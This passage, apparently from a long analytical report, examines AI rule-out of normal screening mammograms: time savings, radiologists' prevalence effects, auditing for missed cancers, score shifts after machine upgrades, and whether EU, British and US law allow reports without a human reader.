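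In general, if the software closes a share *r* of exams, and closed and referred exams take *t*<sub>c</sub> and *t*<sub>r</sub> seconds to read, the share of reading time saved is

*r t*<sub>c</sub> / [*r t*<sub>c</sub> + (1 − *r*) *t*<sub>r</sub>]

If the German tag made radiologists read normal exams faster, those exams would take longer than 39 seconds without it, and the saving in reading time would be between 47% and 60%. If radiologists take a fifth longer on the referred exams once the easy ones are gone, the saving drops to 36%.

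The same times allow a rough comparison of strategies.

| Strategy | Readings saved | Reading time saved |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist reads the lowest-scoring 60%, two read the rest | 30% | 65 hours (23%) |
| AI replaces one radiologist on every exam | 50% | 139 hours (50%) |
| AI closes 60%, two radiologists read the rest | 60% | 130 hours (47%) |
| AI closes 60%, one radiologist reads the rest | 80% | 204 hours (73%) |

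Replacing one radiologist with AI removes fewer readings than closing 60% of exams but saves slightly more time, because it removes long readings as well as short ones. Estimates that assume a single reading speed don't account for this difference. Health Imaging reports that the MASAI team estimated that radiologists read about 50 exams an hour and that about five months of one radiologist's time was saved on 40,000 women. The readings saved in MASAI were second readings of low-risk exams, so a flat rate probably overstates the time saved.

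Reading is also less than half of radiologists' screening work. At Norwegian consensus rates, recall rates and time allowances, screening 10,000 women takes another 150 hours of consensus discussion and 320 hours of further examinations. Rule-out removes some of this work too. In PRAIM, tagged exams accounted for 25% of consensus discussions and 16% of recalls. The middle column below assumes the same shares. The last column instead assumes recalls rise by 70 per 10,000 women, as they did in AITIC.

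| Radiologist hours per 10,000 women | Double reading | 60% closed, readers unchanged | 60% closed, recalls rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 279 | 149 | 149 |
| Consensus | 150 | 113 | 113 |
| Examining recalled women | 320 | 269 | 390 |
| Total | 749 | 531 | 652 |

If radiologists read the same way as before, rule-out saves 29% of screening work, or about 6% of these radiologists' total work. If recalls rise, the saving falls to 13% of screening work. In the strategy proposed by Hovda and colleagues, replacing a reader would save 3.3 working years, but an increase in the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would add 4.6. The time saved therefore depends heavily on how radiologists read the exams that the software refers.

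### Rare targets in the laboratory

People tend to miss targets more often when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) demonstrated this with an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In 2007 Wolfe's group repeated the work with X-ray images of luggage, and the effect persisted even when the researchers made people slow down. A short burst of frequent targets, with feedback, did reduce the effect, according to *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013).

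Rule-out makes cancer less rare among the exams that radiologists still read. If *p* is the share of women with a detectable cancer, and the software closes a share *r* of all exams and a share *m* of those with cancer, the new share is

*p* (1 − *m*) / (1 − *r*)

For the invented 10,000 women, *p* is 0.6%. If the software closes 60% of all exams, including 3% of those with cancer, *p* rises to 0.6% × 0.97 / 0.4, or about 1.5%. Even if it closed no exams with cancer, 60 cancers would remain in 4,000 exams, and *p* would still be about 1.5%. To reach the 50% common in laboratory tests, the software would have to close 98.8% of all exams without closing any with cancer.

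*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on such search tasks. It separated two possible causes of misses, a poorer ability to tell targets from harmless items and a stricter criterion, meaning that people demand more evidence before they report a target. When targets were rare, the criterion became stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, while this ability did not change significantly. If the same holds in screening, radiologists with a filtered list would find more cancers mainly by flagging more women, including healthy ones.

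The shift increased by about 0.054 standard deviations for each percentage point of difference in prevalence. At that rate, a rise from 0.6% to 1.5% would produce a shift of only 0.05, a small fraction of the 1.8. This extrapolation is uncertain because few of the experiments went below 1%, and people might respond more to the ratio (cancer becomes 2.5 times as common) than to the difference. Caruso and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, and larger shifts when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Radiologists rarely get such prompt feedback, so the effect may be weaker in a clinic.

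The cause of the misses is disputed. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that searchers disengage more often when targets are rare. If so, a list with fewer dull exams might help radiologists without making them flag more healthy women. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a laboratory imitation of breast screening in which researchers made targets more common by adding fake ones. Participants found more of the targets, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%.

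### Two experiments with real mammograms

In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the normal screening workload at a large American hospital. They did this over nine months, using invented names. Each exam was read by one of 14 radiologists. Nine months later, six of the same radiologists each read all 100 exams in a single laboratory session of about three hours.

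*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a Swedish study by Hanen Al-Bazzaz and two colleagues, used 758 stored mammograms, again half with cancer. Three radiologists double-read them and held consensus discussions, first without AI and six weeks later with it. Nobody told them how common cancer was. The researchers compared the results with the decisions other radiologists had made on the same exams in ordinary screening.

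| Setting | Share of exams with cancer | Cancers missed | Healthy women flagged or recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| American hospital, routine work | About 1% | 30% | 20% |
| American hospital, laboratory | 50% | 12% | 27% |
| Sweden, original screening | As in ordinary screening | 39% | 2% |
| Sweden, laboratory without AI | 50% | 19% | 33% |
| Sweden, laboratory with AI | 50% | 25% | 14% |

Radiologists missed far fewer cancers in both laboratory experiments. All six American laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed in routine work, so those seven were not hard to see. False alarms rose slightly in the American experiment, possibly by chance, but rose very sharply in the Swedish one.

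Neither experiment isolates the effect of prevalence. A false alarm in a laboratory does not lead to a biopsy, which may make readers more willing to flag mammograms. The Swedish laboratory readers were not the original readers and had no earlier mammograms for comparison, which probably increased their false alarms. An older laboratory experiment by Gur and colleagues, described by Evans and colleagues, found that prevalence did not change radiologists' AUC. A later analysis of its confidence ratings was consistent with a change in criterion, as in the psychologists' search tasks.

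A rule-out programme would also change prevalence far less. In the American experiment, the hidden cancers raised the share of exams with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%. Evans and colleagues thought this rise unlikely to affect how radiologists read, though they assumed this rather than measured it. Closing 60% of exams would cause a proportionally smaller rise, so their assumption counts against citing the study as evidence that rule-out will make radiologists read more accurately.

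If radiologists changed their reading by the full amount on the 4,000 referred exams in the Swedish figures, they would find about 11 or 12 more of the 58 cancers and recall about 1,230 more healthy women. That is roughly 107 needless recalls per extra cancer, close to the 111 that Fan and colleagues inferred for European double reading. At an hour each, those recalls would take more than five times the 218 hours that rule-out saves.

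### Harder lists and the knowledge that AI has filtered them

A list without easy normals is shorter but more demanding. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists may do better with fewer exams, and cite research in which long working days reduced the accuracy of detection. That benefit depends on what radiologists do with the time saved. If a programme gives each radiologist the same number of exams as before, all of them referred, her working day gets longer and harder. The American laboratory session is mildly reassuring, since six radiologists read 100 exams, half of them with cancer, in three hours and missed few cancers. It doesn't show how well they would read after months of such lists.

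Radiologists in a rule-out programme would also know that the software had not classified any of the exams they read as normal. They might treat referral as a warning and recall more women. If they see the AI score, a fairly low one might reassure them too much.

The Swedish experiment offers some evidence of the second risk. After seeing the AI results, one reader changed 66 of 321 positive assessments to negative, and the other changed 102 of 251. Cancer was present in 38% and 31% of these cases, respectively. Changes from negative to positive were rare, two for one reader and four for the other. Readers changed positive assessments to negative more often for distorted tissue and asymmetries than for calcifications, although asymmetry was also the most common sign among the low-scoring screen-detected cancers in Norway. Overall, double reading with AI support missed 39 cancers that the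 radiologists had found without it and found 16 that they had missed.

Hiding the scores would prevent this, but it would also give up the benefits of AI support, which accounted for all of the extra cancers detected in AITIC. It could also affect reading time, though studies have found effects in both directions. Double reading in the Swedish laboratory took 21 seconds per exam without AI and 13 with it, while Al-Bazzaz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI support lengthened reading from 63 to 72 seconds.

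### How much could a small shift change a simulation?

Archive simulations replay old decisions, so they leave out all of these influences, and even small influences can change the results. Suppose that closing 60% of the 10,000 exams loses one cancer that radiologists would have found and avoids 40 needless recalls. The referred exams contain 58 detectable cancers, and radiologists previously found 47 of them. If they now also find one of the other 11, the programme detects as many cancers as before. If their specificity on the referred exams falls by one percentage point, they recall 39 more healthy women, which cancels almost all of the reduction in recalls.

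Both shifts are far smaller than those in the two mammography experiments. If the simulations are wrong, they therefore most likely understate both the cancers found and the women recalled among referred exams. The 11% fall in recalls that Sossavi and colleagues calculated for triage designs is particularly vulnerable to this error, because four of the five studies behind it reuse past decisions. The adjusted false omission rate includes some assumed extra cancers but not the unnecessary recalls that Bernstein and colleagues warn may come with them.

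Bernstein and colleagues propose an experiment in which radiologists read exams without AI and then with several rule-out cut-offs. This would be laborious at realistic cancer rates. To see 50 cancers, each radiologist would have to read about 8,300 exams from an ordinary list or 3,300 from the filtered list, which would take 95 or 38 hours at the Norwegian average of 41 seconds per exam. Hiding known cancers in live work, as Evans and colleagues did, would take less extra effort. Some radiologists could receive the hidden cancers in ordinary lists and others in lists without the low-score exams. Colleagues would read those low-score exams separately during the test.

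## How would missed cancers be noticed if no radiologist looks?

With double reading, a radiologist who begins to overlook cancers can be noticed because her colleagues keep flagging exams that she has passed. When the AI closes an exam without a radiologist, nobody is there to disagree with it. A missed cancer is then found only as an interval cancer, between screening rounds, or at the next round, which is two years later in Norway and three in Britain. Even at that round, the same software may close the woman's exam again.

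A programme could run four checks:

| Check | What it can catch | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Count the share of exams closed | A shift in all scores after a change of machine or software | Days or weeks |
| Reread closed exams at random | Cancers that a radiologist can see, at any score | A year or more, unless the programme is very large |
| Reread exams just below the cut-off | Visible cancers that the AI nearly referred | Usually sooner than random rereading |
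| Match closed exams with a cancer registry | All cancers diagnosed later, visible at screening or not | Two years or more |

### Rereading a sample

In AITIC, standard double reading found 11 cancers in the 19,917 exams that the AI had ruled out as normal, or 5.5 per 10,000. If radiologists reread a random 10% of such exams, they would read 1,992 and expect to find 1.1 cancers. They would find none about one time in three. Finding none would prove little, because a true rate of 15 per 10,000 could also produce a sample with no cancers.

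Such an audit is also a poor way to detect that the software has got worse. If the AI began to miss twice as many cancers, the expected number in the sample would rise from 1.1 to 2.2. A programme that investigated whenever it found at least two cancers would raise a false alarm in 30% of ordinary audits. If it investigated only when it found at least four, false alarms would fall to 3%, but it would detect the doubling only 18% of the time.

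Radiologists would have to reread about 16,500 exams closed by the AI to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the rate of missed cancers, with a 5% false alarm rate. That is more than four fifths of the exams closed in AITIC, so the audit would use up most of the reading saved. At the lower rate in the German PRAIM study, 1.7 cancers per 10,000 exams, they would have to reread more than 50,000. Software that misses fewer cancers therefore needs a larger audit, although a doubling would also harm fewer women.

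A national programme has more exams to sample. If AI closed 60% of Norway's roughly 247,000 exams a year, a 10% sample would contain about 14,800 exams and an expected eight cancers, nearly enough to notice a doubling within a year. But a fault on one machine could easily go unnoticed in a national average.

All these figures assume that the audit finds as many cancers as two ordinary readers. A single radiologist would have found about six of the 11 cancers in AITIC. Only one in 1,800 exams on her list would also show a cancer, and people tend to overlook targets that rare. Hiding known cancers in the list, as Evans and colleagues did in an American hospital, would at least show how many the auditors catch.

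### Rereading the near misses

An audit finds more cancers per exam if it concentrates on exams that the AI nearly referred. In the San Francisco archive of Bernstein and colleagues, a cut-off of 0.20 would have missed 141 cancers that radiologists had found. The 8,444 exams that scored between 0.15 and 0.20 make up a tenth of the closed exams but contain 28 of those cancers, compared with about 14 in a random tenth.

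The advantage depends on how well the software ranks cancers. The same calculation can be done with Larsen and colleagues' Norwegian counts for a programme that rules out mammograms with Transpara scores of 1 to 7.

| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancers in closed exams | 32 | 10 |
| Share of closed exams that scored 7 | 14% | 15% |
| Cancers among exams that scored 7 | 6 of 32 (19%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
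| Cancers among exams that scored 1 | 5 | 0 |

Rereading the exams that scored 7 would have found only slightly more cancers than rereading a random sample of the same size with version 1.7, but more than twice as many with version 2.1. The counts are small, but they suggest that this kind of audit works best for software that ranks cancers well. It would also miss a fault that gave obvious tumours a score of 1. I would therefore split an audit between near misses and a random sample. Permanently rereading every exam in the band below the cut-off would amount to lowering the cut-off.

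### Waiting for the registry

Matching closed exams with a cancer registry covers every woman instead of a sample and requires no rereading, but it is slow. Women enrolled in MASAI from April 2021 to December 2022, and the trial's interval-cancer results appeared in January 2026, according to Science Media Centre Spain. The software could close several more years of exams before registry data revealed a fault.

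The records may also have gaps. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found that local British databases could lack interval cancers. The researchers had to add known cases to bring each service up to the rate in the national system.

A registry count combines the cancers missed because of rule-out with those that radiologists would have missed too. The Norwegian exams that Transpara 1.7 scored from 1 to 7 included 32 screen-detected cancers and 61 interval cancers. If the AI had closed these exams and all 32 women with screen-detected cancers had later developed symptoms, the registry would have shown 93 cancers. With version 2.1, it would have shown 77, of which 10 were screen-detected and 67 were interval cancers. The registry count would have fallen by only 17%, while the number of cancers missed because of rule-out would have fallen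 by 69%. A 17% difference in the registry count between two periods with 80,000 closed exams each could easily be chance.

A review of the closed mammograms would separate the two groups better, but it would add to the delay.

A programme could also bar the AI from closing the same woman's exam twice in a row. A radiologist would then see every regular attender at least every other round and could compare the new mammogram with the one the AI had closed. But if the AI could otherwise close 60% of exams, the rule would reduce that share to between 30% and 38%, depending on how often the same women get low scores.

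### Why a fixed cut-off can close a different share

Suppose the AI closes exams that score below 0.05, and 60% of exams do. A software update to the X-ray machine then changes the contrast of the images, and every AI score falls by a third. Exams that would have scored below 0.075 now score below 0.05. If those make up 70% of exams, the AI now closes 70% instead of 60%, although the women and the cut-off are the same.

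Counting closed exams would reveal this quickly. If the AI normally closes 60% of exams, the share in a batch of 1,000 will usually be between 57% and 63%. A jump to 70% would stand out, and a large service screens 1,000 women in less than two weeks. A rise is more dangerous than a fall because it means the AI is closing exams it used to refer. It is also easier to mistake for an improvement, since it saves work.

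The count does not reveal a change that affects mainly the cancers. The Transpara update, for instance, would have sharply reduced the number of missed cancers while leaving the share of exams closed almost unchanged. An equally large increase in missed cancers could go unnoticed in the same way. The full distribution of scores is more informative. Version 1.7 gave 5.0% of exams a score of 2, while version 2.1 gave 9.1% of exams that score.

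Before an AI update goes live, a programme can run the new version on stored exams with known outcomes. That test doesn't help when the X-ray machine changes, because the stored images come from the old machine.

### Cases in which the scores shifted

The best-known case comes from north-east Scotland, where researchers ran Kheiron's Mia software on exams from 2016 to 2019. Before an upgrade to the mammography machines, Mia flagged 8% to 13% of each month's exams. Afterwards, it flagged 24% to 39%, which Ciurescu and colleagues cite as a threefold rise in recalls. The AI was the same throughout, and the radiologists' accuracy hardly changed.

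Human readers may have had little reason to notice. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) write in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* that the upgrade changed image sharpness in a way hardly visible to the eye. They report that the same version also raised the X-ray dose for small breasts and offered a new way of displaying the skin edge.

A similar shift appeared in London, where Google's software scored exams at 12 sites in late 2023 and early 2024 without affecting anyone's care. The researchers had set its recall cut-offs using images from about 2016. In the first two weeks, the AI flagged 11.3% of exams at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The team then raised the cut-offs, aiming to keep the AI within two percentage points of the first reader. The first reader's rate was then 4.7% at both services, while the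 AI's was 6.7% at one, which met the target, and 10% at the other. The researchers attributed the shift to newer machines, changes in how radiologists read and a different mix of women. They also found that week-to-week variation made drift hard to detect.

In both British cases the scores rose. Under rule-out, higher scores mean that the AI refers more exams, which takes more reading time but does not lead it to rule out more exams of women with cancer. A Swiss study, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026), shows the more dangerous direction, lower scores. It tested version 3.1 of iCAD's ProFound AI on 22,673 exams from three types of machine, first with one recall cut-off for all machines and then with a separate one for each.

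| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score, all exams | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Median score, screen-detected cancers | 75 | 74 | 28 |
| Exams flagged with a shared cut-off | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Cancers not flagged with a shared cut-off | 2 of 62 | 2 of 20 | 12 of 33 |
| Cancers not flagged with separate cut-offs | 4 of 62 | 2 of 20 | 8 of 33 |

If the same lower cut-off were applied to all the machines in Blum and colleagues' study, closing every exam that scored 4 or less, it would rule out about 66% of the Philips exams, compared with little more than a quarter on the other two machines. The study itself did not test rule-out. According to an iCAD executive, the developers had trained the software mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain the difference.

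The make of the machine does not predict the direction of the shift. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, three AI systems scored Swedish exams from GE and Philips machines. Cancer detection fell by 13% to 33% when recall cut-offs set on Philips images were applied to GE images. This implies that the Philips images tended to get higher scores, the opposite of the Swiss result. A programme therefore has to measure the shift for each combination of software and machine.

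Mammography machines operate with many combinations of model, software version and dose setting. Mackenzie and colleagues collected the settings of 498 British machines and found seven models, each running between two and seven versions of the manufacturer's software. Dose settings on Siemens machines ranged from 80% to 150% of the standard. Many of these differences may not affect AI scores, but the audit did not test this.

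### Setting a new cut-off

After a shift, the safe course is to send every exam from the affected machine back to radiologists until that machine has a new cut-off. The quickest way to set one is to score a few thousand recent exams and find the cut-off that closes the same share of exams as before. This requires no diagnoses, but it assumes that the scores of exams with cancer have shifted along with the rest. On the Swiss Philips machines, the software had more trouble separating cancers from normal exams, and even with a separate cut-off it failed to flag a quarter of the cancers. Blum and colleagues conclude that a programme may have to stop using AI on some machines.

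The new cut-off therefore needs a test on known cancers, which accumulate slowly. At six cancers per 1,000 women, finding 100 cancers takes nearly 17,000 exams. In Scotland, the researchers gave the developer about 16,000 exams, including those of 200 women with cancer. So few of these cancers dated from after the upgrade that the researchers had to add 35 more. The developer then set the recall cut-off at 0.27 for the old machine software and 0.43 for the new.

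Programmes may want to fill the gap with older images. In the Swedish study, combining older cancers with recent normal exams changed cancer detection by only −3% to +1%, but combining older normal exams with recent cancers raised false positives by 87% to 130%. The researchers attributed the distortion mainly to changes in machines and their software over the years. Recent normal exams are easy to collect, so programmes have little reason to use old ones.

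Mackenzie and colleagues warn that a service sometimes cannot reverse an upgrade. Upgrading one machine first and comparing its scores with those from the others would limit the damage.

### Which exams should the AI never close?

A low score means little if the images do not show the whole breast, or if the woman has reported something that was not entered into the software. The table lists reasons to send an exam to a radiologist regardless of its score, along with studies that excluded such exams.

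| Ground for referral | Reason | Excluded in |
|---|---|---|
| Breast implants | An implant can hide tissue | AITIC, ScreenTrustCAD, the London study |
| A lump or other symptom | A cancer that the woman can feel may not show on the mammogram | AITIC, the Norwegian version comparison |
| Missing, extra or undersized images | The software expects four standard views | The London study |
| Blurred or badly positioned images | A tumour may be smeared or outside the picture | The London study, the Norwegian version comparison |
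| Earlier removal of a breast | The standard set of views is incomplete | The Scottish study |
| A machine that the software does not support | The scores may be meaningless | The Swiss study |

The Norwegian comparison excluded exams with symptoms or poor images only if they had led to a recall. A newly upgraded machine also belongs on the list until its scores pass a check.

These exclusions reduce the possible saving. In the archive phase of the British study that included the London sites, two people would still have read about 7% of exams because the AI could not process them. In Switzerland, 2% of exams failed for technical reasons even on supported machines.

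One of these exclusions depended on a radiologist. In London, the software skipped exams that the first radiologist had marked for repeat imaging. If no radiologist opens the exam, a radiographer or an automatic check has to judge its quality before the AI can close it. Software also cannot act on a handwritten note about a lump, and eight of the nine British services that the researchers interviewed still used paper to guide their work. These services would have to record symptoms digitally before they let an AI close any exam.

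## Does the law allow a mammogram to be reported without a physician?

In the United States, a federal statute requires a physician to interpret mammograms. In the European Union, companies can already sell software that reports exams without a human reader, but a screening programme must satisfy data protection law, radiation law and national rules before using it. Britain requires a human reader, who can be a specially trained radiographer instead of a physician.

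This question combines four separate ones, and a yes to one does not settle the others. For example, Vara's September 2026 certificate concerns only what the company may sell.

| | European Union | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| May a company sell software that closes exams? | Yes, with a certificate for that purpose | Yes, because European certificates still count there | Not as triage software |
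| May a programme use it that way? | Depends on national rules | Radiation rules stand in the way | No |
| Who answers for the report? | A health professional with that authority under national law | A person whom the employer has authorised | A certified physician, who signs it |
| Who may be liable for a miss? | The manufacturer, the clinic or both | Mainly the health service | Mainly the physician and the facility |

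### What a European certificate covers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Manufacturers need more evidence for higher classes, and software in class IIa or above needs a certificate from an independent body.

Rule 11 of the Regulation, as quoted by the consultancy Johner Institute, puts software that informs diagnostic decisions in class IIa by default. The class rises to IIb if a decision may seriously worsen a person's health or lead to surgery, and to III if it may cause death or irreversible harm. A woman with an aggressive tumour could die if the software closes her exam, so a literal reading puts rule-out software in class III. The same reading would put much ordinary decision support there too, since a radiologist who trusts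 a low score can also miss a tumour. European Commission guidance refers to an international scheme whose criteria also include how critical the patient's condition is and how directly the software's output determines her care. Under that scheme, software that diagnoses a serious condition falls in class IIb, and only software that diagnoses a critical one falls in class III. Breast screening software could plausibly fall in either class.

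Manufacturers of class III devices normally have to run clinical investigations, whereas manufacturers of class IIb devices have more room to rely on existing data. For rule-out, the class could determine whether a study of AI-supported reading is enough or whether the manufacturer has to test the AI on exams that nobody reads.

Under Rule 11, the class of a piece of software doesn't depend on whether a person checks its output. COCIR, a trade body for medical imaging companies, has proposed a version in which it would. In one variant of the proposal, software for situations with a risk of death or serious harm falls in class IIb, or in IIa if a health professional oversees it. Rule-out would then be one class above supervised reading for the same disease. But this variant also abolishes class III for software, the strictest class that autonomous reading could be given today.

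A certificate covers only the purpose the manufacturer has declared, and ScreenPoint Medical states that neither its American clearance nor its European certificate for Transpara covers rule-out. A clinic that already owns Transpara could set up its worklist so that nobody opens exams with low scores, but it would then be using the software outside its certified purpose and taking on responsibilities that normally rest with the manufacturer.

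### Does European law require a person to look at each exam?

Three European laws bear on this, and none of them mentions mammograms that only software has read.

The AI Act of 2024 treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs independent certification, and screening software falls into this category. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, resist trusting it too much, override its output and stop it.

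Article 14 does not require someone to check every output. It ties the amount of oversight to the risk, the context and the system's autonomy, which implies that some autonomy is acceptable. Its one explicit rule for checking individual results applies to systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces, where at least two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers did not write a similar rule for diagnosis. The Basque team of Muñoz de la Parte and colleagues understood European law to forbid AI as the sole reader, but Article 14 is less strict than that.

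A programme would still need more than a nominal supervisor. A person who never opens a closed exam cannot override its result, so oversight would have to work on groups of exams, through audits, counts of closed exams and the power to send all of a machine's exams back to radiologists. It is debatable whether this would be effective oversight. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments had moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties generally apply to software already on the market by then only if its design changes significantly.

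The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the more immediate obstacle, because it already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A normal result could meet that test for a woman with a visible tumour, because it would delay her diagnosis by up to two or three years. The programme can't know in advance which women have a visible tumour, so it would be unwise to rely on the argument that a normal result is insignificant because it doesn't change a woman's health.

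If Article 22 does apply, an automated decision that uses health data is allowed only if the woman gives explicit consent or a law authorises the decision for reasons of substantial public interest. Safeguards are also required in either case.

Requiring consent would reduce the number of exams that AI could close without a human reader. In the survey that Dahlblom and colleagues cite, 59% of women would trust a computer-only reading. If only those women agreed, and the AI could otherwise close 60% of exams, it would close about 35%. Women who refused would need a person to read their exams, and could not be disadvantaged for refusing, so the programme would have to run two systems. A specific law would avoid the need for consent, but a parliament would first have to pass it.

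A signature from a radiologist who has not looked at the images may not solve the problem either. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the European Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if another party relies heavily on it. Although the case was not about medicine, a radiologist who signs hundreds of prefilled normal reports without reading them relies on the software at least as heavily as a bank relies on a credit score.

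The third law is the radiation protection directive, 2013/59/Euratom, which applies because a mammogram is an X-ray. It requires every medical exposure to be under the clinical responsibility of a practitioner, meaning a doctor, dentist or other health professional entitled under national law to take that responsibility. Clinical responsibility includes the "clinical evaluation of the outcome", which for a mammogram means interpreting the image.

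The directive's requirement for clinical evaluation can be read in two ways. On the strict reading, the practitioner or another qualified person has to evaluate each image, because the definition refers to individual exposures. On the looser reading, a practitioner can meet the duty by choosing validated software, setting the rules for its use and taking responsibility for the results. The list of practical tasks that practitioners may delegate to other people favours the strict reading, because it includes image processing but not evaluating the outcome. However, member states write the detailed rules, and one of them could define clinical evaluation so that supervised software satisfies it.

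### Two physicians in Germany, one in Denmark and Sweden

The European Commission's screening guidelines suggest double reading, with consensus or arbitration, over single reading, but they are not binding. In Germany, a binding directive on early cancer detection requires two physicians to read each screening mammogram independently. The directive comes from the Federal Joint Committee, which decides what statutory health insurance covers.

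The German PRAIM sites could use Vara's software under this rule because two radiologists still read every exam. The autonomous version would break the rule because no physician reads the exams the software closes, and sometimes only one reads the others. DenseBreast-info's *Mammography AI Screening Tools, Comparative Tables* describes AI as able to replace a second radiologist in countries that require two. AI may be accurate enough to do this, but one physician and a program do not meet a legal requirement for two physicians.

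German readers also have to read the mammograms of at least 5,000 women a year to keep their authorisation. In PRAIM, the software classed 57% of exams as normal. If radiologists no longer read those exams, each would need a pool of about 11,500 women to reach 5,000 readings. Programmes would have to give the work to fewer readers or lower the minimum, and small sites would find this hardest. British readers have a similar target.

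Denmark and Sweden have gone further in practice, though both kept a radiologist on each exam. Denmark's Capital Region has let AI replace one of two readings for low-score exams since 2021, and AI took over the work of one of the two radiologists at Capio Sankt Göran hospital in Stockholm in 2023. Removing the last radiologist is legally very different from going from two to one. With one radiologist left, a practitioner has evaluated the image, the decision is not solely automated, and someone can overrule the software. None of this is true once the last radiologist is removed. The Danish and Swedish experience therefore shows that the law there tolerates fewer readers, but it is little evidence on whether the law would tolerate having none.

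### Britain: a person, but not always a doctor

British radiographers can qualify to read mammograms. An older article in Diagnostic Imaging describes the training as a week at university followed by about a year of mentoring, with 600 supervised exams and three sets of test cases before certification. Britain therefore decided some time ago to qualify readers by demonstrated skill at the task rather than by medical degree.

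The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 are an obstacle to extending this to software that passes the same kind of test. They require the employer to ensure that every exposure has a recorded clinical evaluation, and they give the duties involved to people with the right training and authorisation, so software can't hold them. An NHS service that wanted to leave exams unread would probably need an amendment to the regulations, or at least a formal interpretation that allows a person to evaluate exams in bulk.

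Separately, the UK National Screening Committee advises ministers on any change to the national programme. In a 2021 review for the committee, Freeman and colleagues found the evidence on AI's accuracy too weak to support its use in breast screening. Their review predates MASAI, PRAIM and AITIC, so it is a poor guide to current software. EDITH should give the committee much better evidence, but only on removing the second reader.

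### Why American law requires a physician

The Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 (42 U.S.C. § 263b) bars a facility from performing mammography without a federal certificate. To keep the certificate, the facility must meet quality standards. The statute requires those standards to include "a requirement that mammograms be interpreted by a physician" with suitable certification and training, and a written report of the results of any mammography examination, signed by the interpreting physician.

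*Quality standards*, section 900.12 of the FDA's regulations in the eCFR, requires each report to name the physician who interpreted the mammogram and give a final assessment, such as "negative" or "suspicious", and one of four grades of breast density. If the physician knows of a lump or other symptom, the report has to address it even when the images look normal.

Together these rules do not allow rule-out. A physician who signed an AI report without reading it would meet the signature requirement but would not have interpreted the mammogram. Sending the images elsewhere doesn't avoid the rules, because the facility that took the mammogram remains responsible for meeting the standards. The definition of a facility excludes those of the Department of Veterans Affairs, but another statute holds that department to standards at least as strict.

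The FDA could not remove the requirement by itself. It can amend its regulations and approve alternatives to individual quality standards, but neither can override the statute.

| Present rule | Where it stands | What rule-out would need |
|---|---|---|
| A certified physician interprets mammograms | Statute | An act of Congress |
| The interpreting physician signs the report | Statute | An act of Congress |
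| The report names that physician | FDA regulation | A new rule on who or what the report names |
| Triage software does not remove exams from the queue | FDA regulation | Authorisation as a different kind of device |

The experience requirement would also be a problem, because an interpreting physician has to read at least 960 exams in 24 months. A radiologist in a small practice who reads 1,000 exams a year would normally read 2,000 in that period, but only 800 if software closed 60% of them. She would then have to read another 160 under supervision before she could resume reading independently. An exam read by two physicians counts for both, so the practice could make up the shortfall by double reading its referred exams, but this would use up some of the time the software saved.

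### Why triage software may reorder the list but not shorten it

Several products already sort American mammograms by how suspicious they look. The FDA cleared them as triage and notification software, which alerts clinicians to images that may be urgent. Under section 892.2080 of the federal regulations, as reproduced by FindLaw, such software "does not remove cases from a reading queue" and runs in parallel with the standard of care, which remains the default for every exam. The FDA record for one cleared product, as reproduced by Innolitics, contains the same conditions.

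The restriction explains why the category carries fairly light requirements. If the software wrongly gives a low priority to the exam of a woman with cancer, a radiologist reads it on Thursday instead of Monday and can still recall her. If the software had removed the exam from the list, nobody would read it, and her diagnosis may be delayed by two years instead of three days. Software that removes exams therefore needs stronger evidence than software that only sorts them.

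A clinic cannot legally use the sorting software to close exams without a physician. Doing so would break the rule requiring a physician and the mammography regulations' requirement that every device have FDA authorisation for its intended use. The clinic can legally put all the low-score exams in one batch for a radiologist to read quickly. The German reading times suggest that this would save some time, though far less than leaving the batch unread.

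In December 2025, the FDA asked for comments on a petition to exempt some radiology software from the usual review before sale. According to PolicyRisk's *FDA Mulls Skipping Approvals for Radiology AI Aids* (2025), the petition covers software for detection, diagnosis, triage and notification. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reports that the petitioners would rely more on surveillance after sale and want to encourage a "try-first" culture. Comments closed on 27 February 2026. If the FDA agreed in full, triage software would reach clinics sooner, but it would still have to leave every exam in the queue. The petition concerns permission to sell devices, while the main barrier to rule-out is the law on who interprets mammograms.

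### Where the professional bodies stand

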